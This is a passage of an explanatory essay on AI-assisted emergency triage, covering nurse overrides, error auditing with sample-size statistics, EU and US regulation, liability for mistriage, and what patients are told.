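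Physician's Weekly summarises a study from a Canadian hospital, where nurses changed 19,566 of 229,744 computer-assigned triage levels (8.5%), mostly to a more urgent one. Among the visits they changed, patients the nurses placed at levels 4 and 5 were less likely to be admitted, need intensive care or die than patients the computer had placed there. The nurses seem to have noticed sick patients whose computer-assigned level was not urgent enough.

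In Taiwan, *Validation of a five-level triage system in pediatric trauma* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found nearly the opposite. Nurses changed the triage levels of only 1,144 of 45,364 injured children (2.5%), and 96% of the changes were to a less urgent level. About 83% of these children were under three, and their median heart rate was 150, against 101 for the others. The scale includes heart rate, but a nurse can also see when fear or crying has raised it.

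These overrides look well judged on the whole. Of the children whose levels the nurses changed, 2.6% were admitted to hospital or died, compared with 5.5% of the rest, and the final levels predicted hospital care slightly better than the computer's did (0.77 against 0.75, where 0.5 is chance). However, nine of the 1,144 went to intensive care. Because most of the changes were downward, a department would want to read those nine records first.

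Neither rate shows which staff checked more carefully. Even within the Taiwanese study, where all the nurses used the same scale, those at the academic centres changed 1.5% of levels and those at the district hospitals changed 4.1%. The academic nurses may have been more deferential, or busier, or have seen fewer crying toddlers. Three hypothetical departments illustrate the problem.

| Per 1,000 patients | Department A | Department B | Department C |
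| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong ones corrected | 60 | 8 | 7 |
| Right ones spoiled | 20 | 72 | 1 |
| **Override rate** | **8%** | **8%** | **0.8%** |
| **Correct in the end** | **940** | **836** | **996** |

A and B have the same override rate, but B's staff override at random and make things much worse. C's staff catch seven errors in ten, though their override rate is low enough to look like rubber-stamping. A hospital that set a target for overrides would reward B as much as A.

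The log also omits overrides in which physicians follow the ESI guidance and see a patient early without changing the level. A department could capture some of these by looking for patients whom physicians saw well before others at the same level, or by giving physicians a button for "seen early, level too low".

In the Taiwanese hospitals, the triage notes recorded both the computer's original level and the nurse's final one, so physicians could see whether the nurse had changed it. Other departments could do the same at almost no cost.

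### The errors that everyone accepted

An override leaves a trace that someone can investigate, but nothing in the record distinguishes accepting a wrong triage level from accepting a right one. Staff seldom discover the error from the patient's outcome either because, as Hinson told Brooks, they "very rarely get information about what happened to our patients".

Reviewing only overrides therefore makes the tool look more accurate than it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the physician overrode 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations. Someone who reviewed only her overrides would find those 60 and conclude that the tool errs 6% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. The estimate would fall further if staff noticed fewer errors, and if they noticed none, the log would be empty and the tool would appear perfect.

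An automatic search of the records would find some of the missing 40. It could list every patient at levels 3 to 5 who reached intensive care within a few hours, or who went home and returned within two days with a serious diagnosis. These are close to the cases Hinson wants nurses to hear about. The search needs few resources, and every department with electronic records should run it. But it finds only the patients who came to visible harm at the same hospital. It misses the haemorrhage that a physician happened to spot in the corridor, and it can't measure how common under-triage is.

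For that, a department needs to review a random sample of visits, including those where everyone agreed. Two experienced clinicians would separately read what was known at triage (complaint, vital signs, history and the nurse's note) and assign a level. They should not see the AI's level, the nurse's level or the outcome, because physicians in the experiments moved towards wrong advice when they saw it, and reviewers probably would too. A third clinician would settle disagreements before the department compared the final level with what the AI recommended and what the staff did.

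A review that finds nothing wrong is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true rate of under-triage is *p*, the chance of finding no cases in *n* reviewed visits is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a sample of 300 with no under-triage is still consistent with a true rate of about 1%, by the usual 95% standard. In a department with 200 arrivals a day, that rate means two under-triaged patients daily. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate after a review that finds no errors is 3 divided by the number of cases.

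| Cases reviewed, no misses found | Highest true rate still plausible |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | 11% |
| 72 (six a month for a year) | 4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The second row is roughly what conscientious departments do now. Chris Dellinger, then president of the Emergency Nurses Association, told Brooks that she pulls several charts a month to go over with her triage nurses. These reviews are good teaching, but they cover far too few cases to measure an error rate.

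The first row matters because staff need rates for particular kinds of patient. At Mount Sinai, about 8% of visits were for abdominal pain, so a random sample of 300 would include about 25 such patients. Even if a review found no under-triage among those 25, the true rate for abdominal pain could still be one in nine. A department worried about abdominal pain should sample more of those patients and weight the results when it calculates the overall rate.

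Reviewers also miss errors, because they read the same record as the software. If nobody wrote down the woman's last period, they may well agree with the software on level 3. If reviewers recognise only half of the real under-triage, finding none in a sample of 300 still allows a true rate as high as 2%. Sibilio and colleagues avoid part of this problem by having experts watch triage as it happens, which gives better evidence but is much more expensive. A cheaper compromise is to show reviewers the outcome after they have committed to a level, and to list separately the cases where the record itself was the problem.

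Reviewing 25 visits a month, with two people spending five minutes on each, would take about 50 hours of staff time a year. With a gain of millions of dollars in half a year, a hospital could probably afford that.

### A report for the people who use the tool

A physician deciding whether to believe the AI's triage level of 3 needs the results in a form she can apply to the patient in front of her. They are of little use in a governance committee's minutes. The essentials could fit on one page, as in this invented example.

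| Entry | What the page might say |
| --- | --- |
| Under-triage by complaint and group | Women aged 15–50 with abdominal pain, accepted at level 3: 4 of 160 belonged at level 2 (2.5%; plausibly 0.7% to 6.3%) |
| Missing inputs | Respiratory rate missing for 3 of those 4, and for 19 of the other 156 |
| Model version | Version 3.2 since 4 March; all figures are from this version |
| Overrides reviewed | 212 in total: 130 right, 61 wrong, 21 unclear |
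| Known failures | The tool has no field for last period and can't detect a pregnancy that is not in the record |

The first two rows are more useful together than separately. A 2.5% chance of under-triage is too low to justify raising the triage level of every such patient, even if under-triage is ten times as bad as over-triage, because the threshold at that ratio is 9%. But 3 of the 22 patients with no recorded respiratory rate were under-triaged (14%), compared with 1 of the 138 whose rate was recorded. A physician who sees that the rate is missing therefore has a reason to doubt that patient's triage level. That reason rests on three patients and might disappear next quarter, so the page should show counts as well as percentages, and state how many visits it covers.

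The department must also say how it decides that a level was wrong. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Inspira Health, another user of KATE, had an under-triage rate of 23.2% across all visits before it adopted the tool, and 51.1% for high-risk presentations. Sax and colleagues found a rate of 3.3% in California. The sevenfold difference probably comes mostly from how under-triage was defined, since Inspira's nurses are unlikely to have been that much worse. A clinician who moved between the two hospitals and compared their pages would be badly misled.

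Published studies can't replace the local figures because TriageGO uses a separate model for each site, trained on that hospital's past patients. The version in one department may fail on patients whom the version in another handles well. The version date also matters, because an update can change which patients the model fails on. If the vendor updates the model halfway through the year, a sample of 300 cases contains 150 from each version, and finding no errors in the new version's 150 is still consistent with an error rate of 2%.

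Research can still suggest which groups to watch first. After TriageGO arrived, nurses placed more young patients at the low-urgency levels, and chest pain became more common at those levels (Jikguard). Most of those changes may have been correct, but the new pattern could hurt a young patient whose chest pain has a serious cause. Sax told Brooks that her team also found more mistriage among patients who took high-risk medicines, had more existing illnesses, or had recently been in intensive care.

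Overrides need careful review before they are reported, because the outcome alone can't show whether an override was reasonable. If a nurse raises a patient to level 2 and he turns out well, she may have been wrong, or the prompt care may have saved him. Blind reviewers can judge the decision from the triage record. The report should not name individuals, because a nurse who expects her overrides to appear beside a count of mistakes will override less often, even when she would be right to.

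### Whether feedback changes reliance

There is only indirect evidence that such a report would change anyone's decisions. Brooks cites a review of research in which regular triage education improved accuracy, but general teaching is different from telling people where a tool fails. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, lists insufficient measurement of clinicians' acceptance among the field's problems, so there is little evidence to draw on.

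In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians learned every patient's outcome immediately and still believed a useless label, which suggests that seeing individual results is not enough. A tally sets the two groups side by side, which is part of the comparison those physicians failed to make. It might still fail if staff read it once and forget it by the next shift. The software could help by showing the relevant row only when it applies, for example when a woman with abdominal pain has no respiratory rate on record.

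Hospital groups could test the report's effect by giving it to some departments several months before others and using blind review to compare how many wrong and right recommendations staff override. To detect a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of errors caught, researchers would need about 90 wrong recommendations in each group. That would take 900 reviewed visits per group if the tool errs 10% of the time, and 3,000 if it errs 3% of the time. A single department reviewing 25 visits a month would need ten years to reach 3,000, so the study would need more than one department.

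## What the law requires, who is liable and what patients are told

Hospitals that give their staff a report on an AI tool's performance do so by choice. Regulators in Europe and the United States have focused on what developers must document about a tool as a whole. Neither jurisdiction clearly requires triage software to warn a physician when its recommendation for a particular patient is doubtful.

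### Emergency triage in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. Point 5(d) of that annex, in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending ambulances, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

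ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 6 AI Act Classification rules for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the rule that listed systems are high-risk unless they pose no significant risk, for example because they only improve the result of work a person has already finished. A developer might claim this exception for a tool like KATE, which alerts the nurse after she has chosen a triage level. The claim would probably fail, because the exception excludes systems that profile people, and predicting how ill someone is from their personal data looks like profiling.

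The European Commission's guidance on these provisions is still in draft. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* quotes a draft in which emergency triage systems "may qualify" as high-risk. Under the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), developers assess for themselves whether they can use the exception. But they could not avoid the rules by putting triage inside a larger product, because under the draft, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, one module with a listed use makes the whole system high-risk.

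Article 13 of the Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover its intended purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could make it unsafe and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

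These duties would give a physician more information than she often has now. If the instructions disclosed that a tool under-triaged older patients more often, she could treat a patient's age as a sign that the tool may be wrong. But a developer could arguably comply with a tool that shows "90% confident" beside every triage level, as long as 90% was its true accuracy. That figure wouldn't help her identify which recommendations are wrong, and neither would knowing about automation bias. Article 14 could be read more strictly, since a physician can hardly interpret a "3" correctly if she doesn't know that it was nearly a "2". Nobody can yet say whether regulators will read it that way.

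The duties also do not apply yet. When van Kolfschooten (2024) described the final text, the whole Act was due to apply by August 2027. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules. Validaitor (2026), a company that sells AI compliance services, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for emergency triage and 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. Triage software can fall under both headings, and a developer whose tool does would be unwise to plan for the later date.

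Until then, data protection law gives European patients some protection. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* cites Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which limits significant decisions based solely on automated processing. According to official guidance, a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A nurse who accepts every triage level the AI suggests within two seconds would struggle to meet that standard, although the hospital would still record each one as a human decision.

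### The FDA's test of independent review

The first question in American law is instead whether the software is a medical device. Congress exempted decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four criteria. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it reissued on 29 January.

A tool that assigned level 3 to the woman with abdominal pain would probably meet the first two criteria. It analyses no medical images, and the FDA does not generally count one set of routine vital signs as a disqualifying "pattern". Her age, complaint and blood pressure are ordinary medical information. The tool might not meet the third criterion, which requires software to support the clinician's judgement without giving a specific diagnostic or treatment output or directive. A single triage level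 may be too specific.

The fourth criterion is the closest American law comes to addressing informed acceptance. The developer must intend the clinician to be able to "independently review the basis" for the recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it. The FDA recommends that developers meet this test by describing plainly how they built and validated the software, including the data and the study results. It also recommends showing relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.

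One of the FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. Its labelling summarises its performance, and the clinician has enough time to read the evidence. The tool still fails the fourth criterion because the clinician can't see which information it took from the record, whether the developer kept training and test data separate, or which variables drove the recommendation.

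Triage software fails for a simpler reason. The FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive decision to meet the criterion at all, because a clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review its basis. The guidance contains no example of an emergency department's five-level scale, but it has several close relatives:

| Software | FDA's classification |
| --- | --- |
| Suggests a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Exempt, if it meets the other criteria |
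| Suggests a pathway for acute back pain after an injury | Device |
| Raises an alarm for possible sepsis or stroke | Device |
| Advises whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre | Device |

A tool that picks out patients who cannot wait is much more like the last three. If it fails the test, the FDA can regulate it as a device, which may include reviewing it before sale, but the tool is not banned.

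The FDA advises developers to display missing inputs as a way to qualify for the exemption, but urgent triage software cannot qualify however good its display is. Under this test, developers therefore gain no regulatory benefit from pointing out a missing respiratory rate to the users who have the least time to notice it. The FDA could still ask for such a warning when it reviews a device, but the guidance does not cover the requirements for devices.

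Lawyers have criticised how the FDA's guidance treats urgency. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA moved its limit on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth without defining "time-critical". Cooley, another law firm, objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that physicians make urgent decisions constantly and that the FDA supports its view of automation bias with a single article from 2004.

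Cooley is right that the evidence is thin. In Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment, a countdown moved experts closer to the AI's predictions but did not make them abandon more correct answers. But the FDA's conclusion does not depend on automation bias. A nurse with a few minutes per patient cannot read a validation study during triage, whether or not haste makes her trust the AI more. She could read it beforehand, but it would not tell her what was missing from a particular patient's record.

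### The federal rules on model information

A second set of American rules covered the records systems through which many hospitals run such software. Developers of federally certified systems had to provide information about the predictive tools they supplied, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). These disclosures, which regulators called "AI model cards", were meant to show hospitals how a developer had designed and tested a model.

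The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, published a final rule in October that ends the model-information requirement on 28 December 2026. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that the rule removes the entire requirement, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. A second law firm's account, Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), adds that annual reviews end too. After public comment, ONC dropped many of its other proposed cuts, removing 14 certification criteria instead of 34, but still removed this requirement.

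ONC's reason, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, was that developers reported little engagement from clinical users. That is believable, since a model card is the same for every patient and a busy physician has little use for it.

But people other than the physician at the desk also need this kind of information, such as someone choosing a tool for the hospital or deciding which patients to include in a safety review. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals can still demand the same details in their contracts. A large hospital group will probably get them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

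### One patient, two lawsuits

Suppose a physician is doing triage herself when the woman with the ruptured ectopic pregnancy arrives. In one version, the software wrongly recommends level 3, the physician accepts the recommendation, and the woman bleeds for two hours in the waiting room. In the other, the software correctly recommends level 2, but the physician changes it to 3, and the woman waits and bleeds just as long.

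In a negligence case, the patient must show that the physician owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused foreseeable harm. Courts judge breach against the standard of care. In England, *Bolam* established that a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. Under *Bolitho*, the court must also be satisfied that the practice has a logical basis. American courts use similar tests based on what a reasonably competent physician would have done, though the tests differ between states.

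Under each of these tests, a court would ask what a competent physician would have done with the information she had or should have obtained, not whether the software was right.

| | Fast pulse and low blood pressure on record | Normal readings and an unremarkable history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Accepts wrong level 3** | Hard to defend, because the readings should have made her reconsider | Probably defensible |
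| **Overrides right level 2** | Harder still, because the readings and the software both pointed to level 2 | Defensible with a good reason, but the record shows that she rejected correct advice |

The right-hand column assumes that she took a proper history. If nobody asked a 28-year-old woman with abdominal pain about her last period, a court could find that omission negligent even though nothing on the screen was wrong.

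The patient also has to prove that the two-hour delay caused her injury. If she would have suffered the same injury even had she gone in at level 2 and reached surgeons two hours earlier, her claim for that injury fails, however careless the triage was.

Jurors may apply these tests less neatly than lawyers do. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to judge a physician whose patient was harmed after the physician accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. Participants judged the physician more reasonable for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it, but rejecting advice to give non-standard care did not improve their judgment of the physician to a comparable degree.

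The study closest to the override case is *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* by Bernstein and colleagues (2025). Participants considered a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. They were more likely to find against the radiologist if an AI had detected the abnormality than if no AI had been involved. They were more lenient when told how often the AI was wrong.

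That last result gives physicians a practical reason to want their department's error rates. Most warnings about an accurate tool can be false alarms, and a physician who dismissed one after examining the patient could show a jury the figures. Without them, jurors would see only that a computer had been right and she had not. (Both experiments used short written cases, with none of the expert testimony and deliberation of a real trial, and neither concerned triage.)

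Fear of a lawsuit gives physicians more reason to raise a patient's urgency level than to lower it. Lowering the level against the software's advice creates a record that could look terrible later. Raising it against the advice rarely harms that patient, and the people who wait longer as a result are unlikely to know why. A physician who wanted only to avoid being sued would therefore accept every high level and raise many of the low ones. This might do little damage in a quiet department, but in a crowded one it would delay the patients who most need to be seen, and the harm would rarely lead to a lawsuit.

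### Blame without the means to prevent the error

Calling the physician the final decision-maker can make her responsible for an error she had no realistic chance of noticing. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, by Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, describes a junior emergency doctor whose department tells her to use an AI system for chest pain. She believes the system is more accurate than the average cardiologist. For one patient, it gives condition A a 76% probability, B 13% and several rarer conditions a combined 11%. She treats him for A, but he has one of the rare conditions, for which that treatment is dangerous. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett compare overruling the system to overruling a senior colleague on the telephone, and they call it a "legal fiction" that such systems only advise.

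The example is persuasive about the pressure on the doctor, but she did have some information she could use, because the screen showed a 24% chance of a different condition. A doctor about to give a risky treatment should ask whether it would be dangerous if the patient had one of the other possible conditions. Physicians in the experiments also caught some wrong advice. The objection is much stronger when the display shows only a "3", the readings are normal and the patient looks well.

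In that situation, a court would probably not find the physician negligent, since a reasonable colleague would have done the same. The patient would then bear the loss. Holm and colleagues argue that as tools become more accurate, fewer patients will be harmed, but those who are will find it harder to win compensation.

As a hypothetical example, suppose wrong triage levels harm 24 patients a year without the software and 10 with it. If a quarter of the 24 could prove negligence, 6 would receive compensation and 18 would not. If only one of the 10 could prove it, 9 would go without. The software would halve the number of uncompensated patients, so patients as a group would not be worse off, but an injured patient's chance of compensation would fall from 25% to 10%.

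**Sharing liability with the hospital.** The hospital chooses the tool, sets the staffing and decides whether to show a warning. In England, a patient can sue a hospital trust as the doctor's employer, or directly for failing to provide a safe system of care. This puts some of the cost on the organisation that could have prevented the error. A hospital would be an obvious defendant if it kept an obsolete tool when it could afford a better one. It might also be one if it turned off the display of missing readings, or told staff to trust the software without ever reviewing the recommendations they accepted.

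The patient still has to find out whom to sue, and that may require an expensive investigation of the software. A trust that receives a claim may bring the developer into the case, which adds more lawyers and another argument over whether the data or the model caused the error.

To win an ordinary negligence claim against the developer, a patient would have to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm, which is difficult if nobody can explain why the model made the error. Product liability avoids this problem because the patient has to prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

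Holm and colleagues think a claim that the software is defective works best for systematic errors. If triage software has no field for the last menstrual period and repeatedly under-triages women with ectopic pregnancies, a patient harmed this way can argue that the design is defective. A model that misses one patient in a hundred for no discernible reason is harder to call defective, especially if its competitors miss as many. Showing that a competitor would have caught the error may not help either. Two systems that each detect 97% of cancers can miss different patients, so missing a cancer that the other system detects does not prove that a system fell below a reasonable standard.

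In 2021, it was also unclear in some countries whether software counted as a product. The EU has since revised its Product Liability Directive to include software, and the new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In Britain, where the older law still applies, the developer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. In some places, a developer may argue that the physician was a "learned intermediary" between the product and the patient, in which case the dispute again depends on what she could have noticed.

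Some scholars have suggested making the AI system a legal person that patients could sue. The system would own nothing, so someone would have to insure it, and a court would have to decide what carelessness means for a mathematical model. This seems to offer little beyond what requiring the developer to carry insurance would achieve.

Under a no-fault scheme, compensation depends on whether the outcome was unexpected and harmful. The patient doesn't have to prove why the software failed or whether another physician would have followed its advice.

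New Zealand has had a no-fault compensation scheme for all personal injuries since 1974. Injured people give up the right to sue for damages. Claims handlers gather the evidence and issue a written decision, which the patient can appeal. From 1992 patients had to show a medical error, but the government dropped that condition in 2005. The scheme now covers treatment injuries that were not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the care. As a result, more people receive compensation and the scheme costs more. General taxation and a levy on earners pay for it.

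Holm and colleagues propose a fund for AI errors, financed by the state, developers or both. The fund could pay the patient first and then pursue the developer if the design was at fault. This would partly answer the usual criticism that no-fault schemes remove the incentive to be careful. Patients could still sue a physician who had clearly breached her duty, for example by accepting level 5 for someone in shock.

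This is the most convincing of the three replies when a patient is harmed by an error that nobody could reasonably have caught, but it would be harder to run for triage than for surgery. A surgeon who cuts the wrong artery causes a new injury, while a patient who waits too long suffers from the disease she arrived with. A claims handler would still have to judge whether she would have done better if triaged at level 2, which is much the same causal question a court faces.

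A no-fault fund might also help fill the gap in hospitals' override logs, because claims would reveal some wrong triage levels that everyone had accepted, and staff could report them with less fear of being sued. But it would not help the physician recognise the next wrong recommendation. She would still need the warnings and displays discussed earlier.

### Whether patients should be told

In American states that use a reasonable-patient standard for consent, the case for telling patients about the AI's role depends on whether that role is material, meaning that it would matter to their decision to accept the care.

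*Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) cites surveys suggesting that many patients would think differently about their care if they knew AI had guided it.

| Finding among US adults | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI | 60% |
| Had low expectations that AI would improve important aspects of their care | 70–80% |
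| Trusted health systems to use AI responsibly | about a third |
| Said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified about AI in their care | 63% |

These figures are a good reason to tell patients, but they do not establish that the information is legally material, because a person can want to know something that wouldn't change any decision. The surveys also asked about AI in general, and someone who dislikes the idea of a physician relying on AI might feel differently about a nurse who glances at an AI-suggested triage level after taking the patient's pulse.

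Mello and colleagues also set out the main counter-argument. Physicians rarely tell patients about automatic electrocardiogram readers, rule-based risk scores or the reference summaries they look up, although all of these affect treatment. It therefore seems arbitrary to single out a triage tool for disclosure because its developer calls it AI.

The comparison is fair for some tools. A physician can look at the electrocardiogram herself and add up a simple risk score by hand, and if she routinely does so, the patient is relying on her judgement. The argument is weaker when she can't check the recommendation or usually doesn't. Patients should then be told because the software may determine how long they wait, and the same reason would apply to an old-fashioned formula that nobody could check.

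Patients also have little to decide at a triage desk. Nobody asks them to consent to a triage level, and in most departments they could hardly choose a different method of sorting. A hospital could let them ask for an assessment without the software, which would add little work where a nurse already sees everyone. If the tool is more accurate than the nurse, however, patients who opt out will be under-triaged more often, and they would need to know this for their refusal to be informed.

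### Emergencies and state disclosure laws

A physician can treat an emergency patient without consent when the patient is unable to give it and waiting would be dangerous. This exception covers an unconscious patient at level 1, but it does not obviously cover the large majority of patients, who sit in the waiting room and can read a notice.

No single US federal law requires broad disclosure of AI in health care (Knutsson, *AI disclosure in healthcare*), so the rules depend on the state. *13 state healthcare AI laws to know* (Diaz, 2026) includes California and Rhode Island among the states with such laws. Knutsson reports a legal analysis that found disclosure duties mostly in four areas: clinical messages to patients, insurers' reviews of treatment, claims decisions and mental health. A recommendation that only the triage nurse sees falls outside all four. California's law on AI-written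 messages, for instance, covers what the patient receives and exempts messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed.

Texas goes further with its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *TRAIGA*, a provider who uses AI in a health care service must clearly and conspicuously disclose this to the patient no later than the day the service begins. In an emergency, the statute lets the provider delay the disclosure until it is reasonably possible. Patients cannot sue under the Act. The state's attorney general enforces it after giving the offender 60 days to correct the violation. Penalties for violations that cannot be corrected run from $80,000 to $200,000 each.

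Lawyers describe the scope of Texas' AI law differently. Mondaq's *Texas' AI Law Is Now In Effect* (2026), written for employers, presents the disclosure duties as applying to government agencies. If that reading also held for health care, a public hospital would have to tell patients that it uses AI, but a private one might not. The difference may matter less than it seems, because another Texas law, Senate Bill 1188, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to tell their patients. It is unclear whether assigning an urgency level counts as diagnosis, so a Texas hospital would be sensible to put up a notice anyway.

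Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require hospitals to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III helps make decisions about them. This requirement, which has been postponed, will cover emergency triage.

### Disclosing an unknown error rate

Most of these laws require physicians or hospitals to disclose that they use AI. A patient might reasonably care more about how often the AI is wrong, which the physician often doesn't know. The physician may not even know that software was involved if the record shows only a triage score of "3".

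She should not fill the gap with the vendor's accuracy figure unless she explains that it was measured on other patients, possibly at another hospital. She should also be careful about assuring patients that "a doctor checks every recommendation." That may be true, but patients will take it to mean that the doctor would notice a mistake. In the dermatology and lung pathology experiments, wrong advice reduced the number of correct answers physicians gave by about a third.

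The physician can truthfully describe the software's role and her own. She might tell the woman with abdominal pain: "A computer program suggested that you could wait. I don't know how often it is wrong for patients like you. Your pulse is fast and your blood pressure is low, so I want you seen now." The patient most needs to hear the last sentence. If the physician agreed with the program, she could give her own reasons.

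The two American standards for disclosure lead to different results when a physician doesn't know the program's error rate. Under the standard based on what a reasonable physician would disclose, she may have nothing to disclose about it, since her colleagues don't know it either. But she may have to tell patients that the rate is unknown if the standard is what a reasonable patient would find significant. Many people would want to know that their hospital uses a program to rank them and has never measured how often it ranks them too low.

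Leaving that disclosure to the physician alone would be unfair, because she cannot calculate an error rate from her own shifts. The hospital could calculate one by reviewing a random sample of visits, and put the result on the notice in the waiting room: "Last year we reviewed 300 visits. The program's suggestion was too low in 4 of them." A hospital that has done no review could say so on the notice, and the embarrassment might encourage it to start one.

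Neither statement helps the patient with her own case. To do that, staff would have to tell her what information the software had: "The program has your age, your pain and your blood pressure. It has no record of a pregnancy." She is probably the only person in the building who knows that her last period was eight weeks ago. Reading back the main inputs might take ten seconds per patient, or a little over half an hour a day in a department with 200 arrivals. None of the disclosure laws described above requires this, and nobody appears to have tested it, but it would let the patient correct the record before the physician decides whether to trust the triage level.
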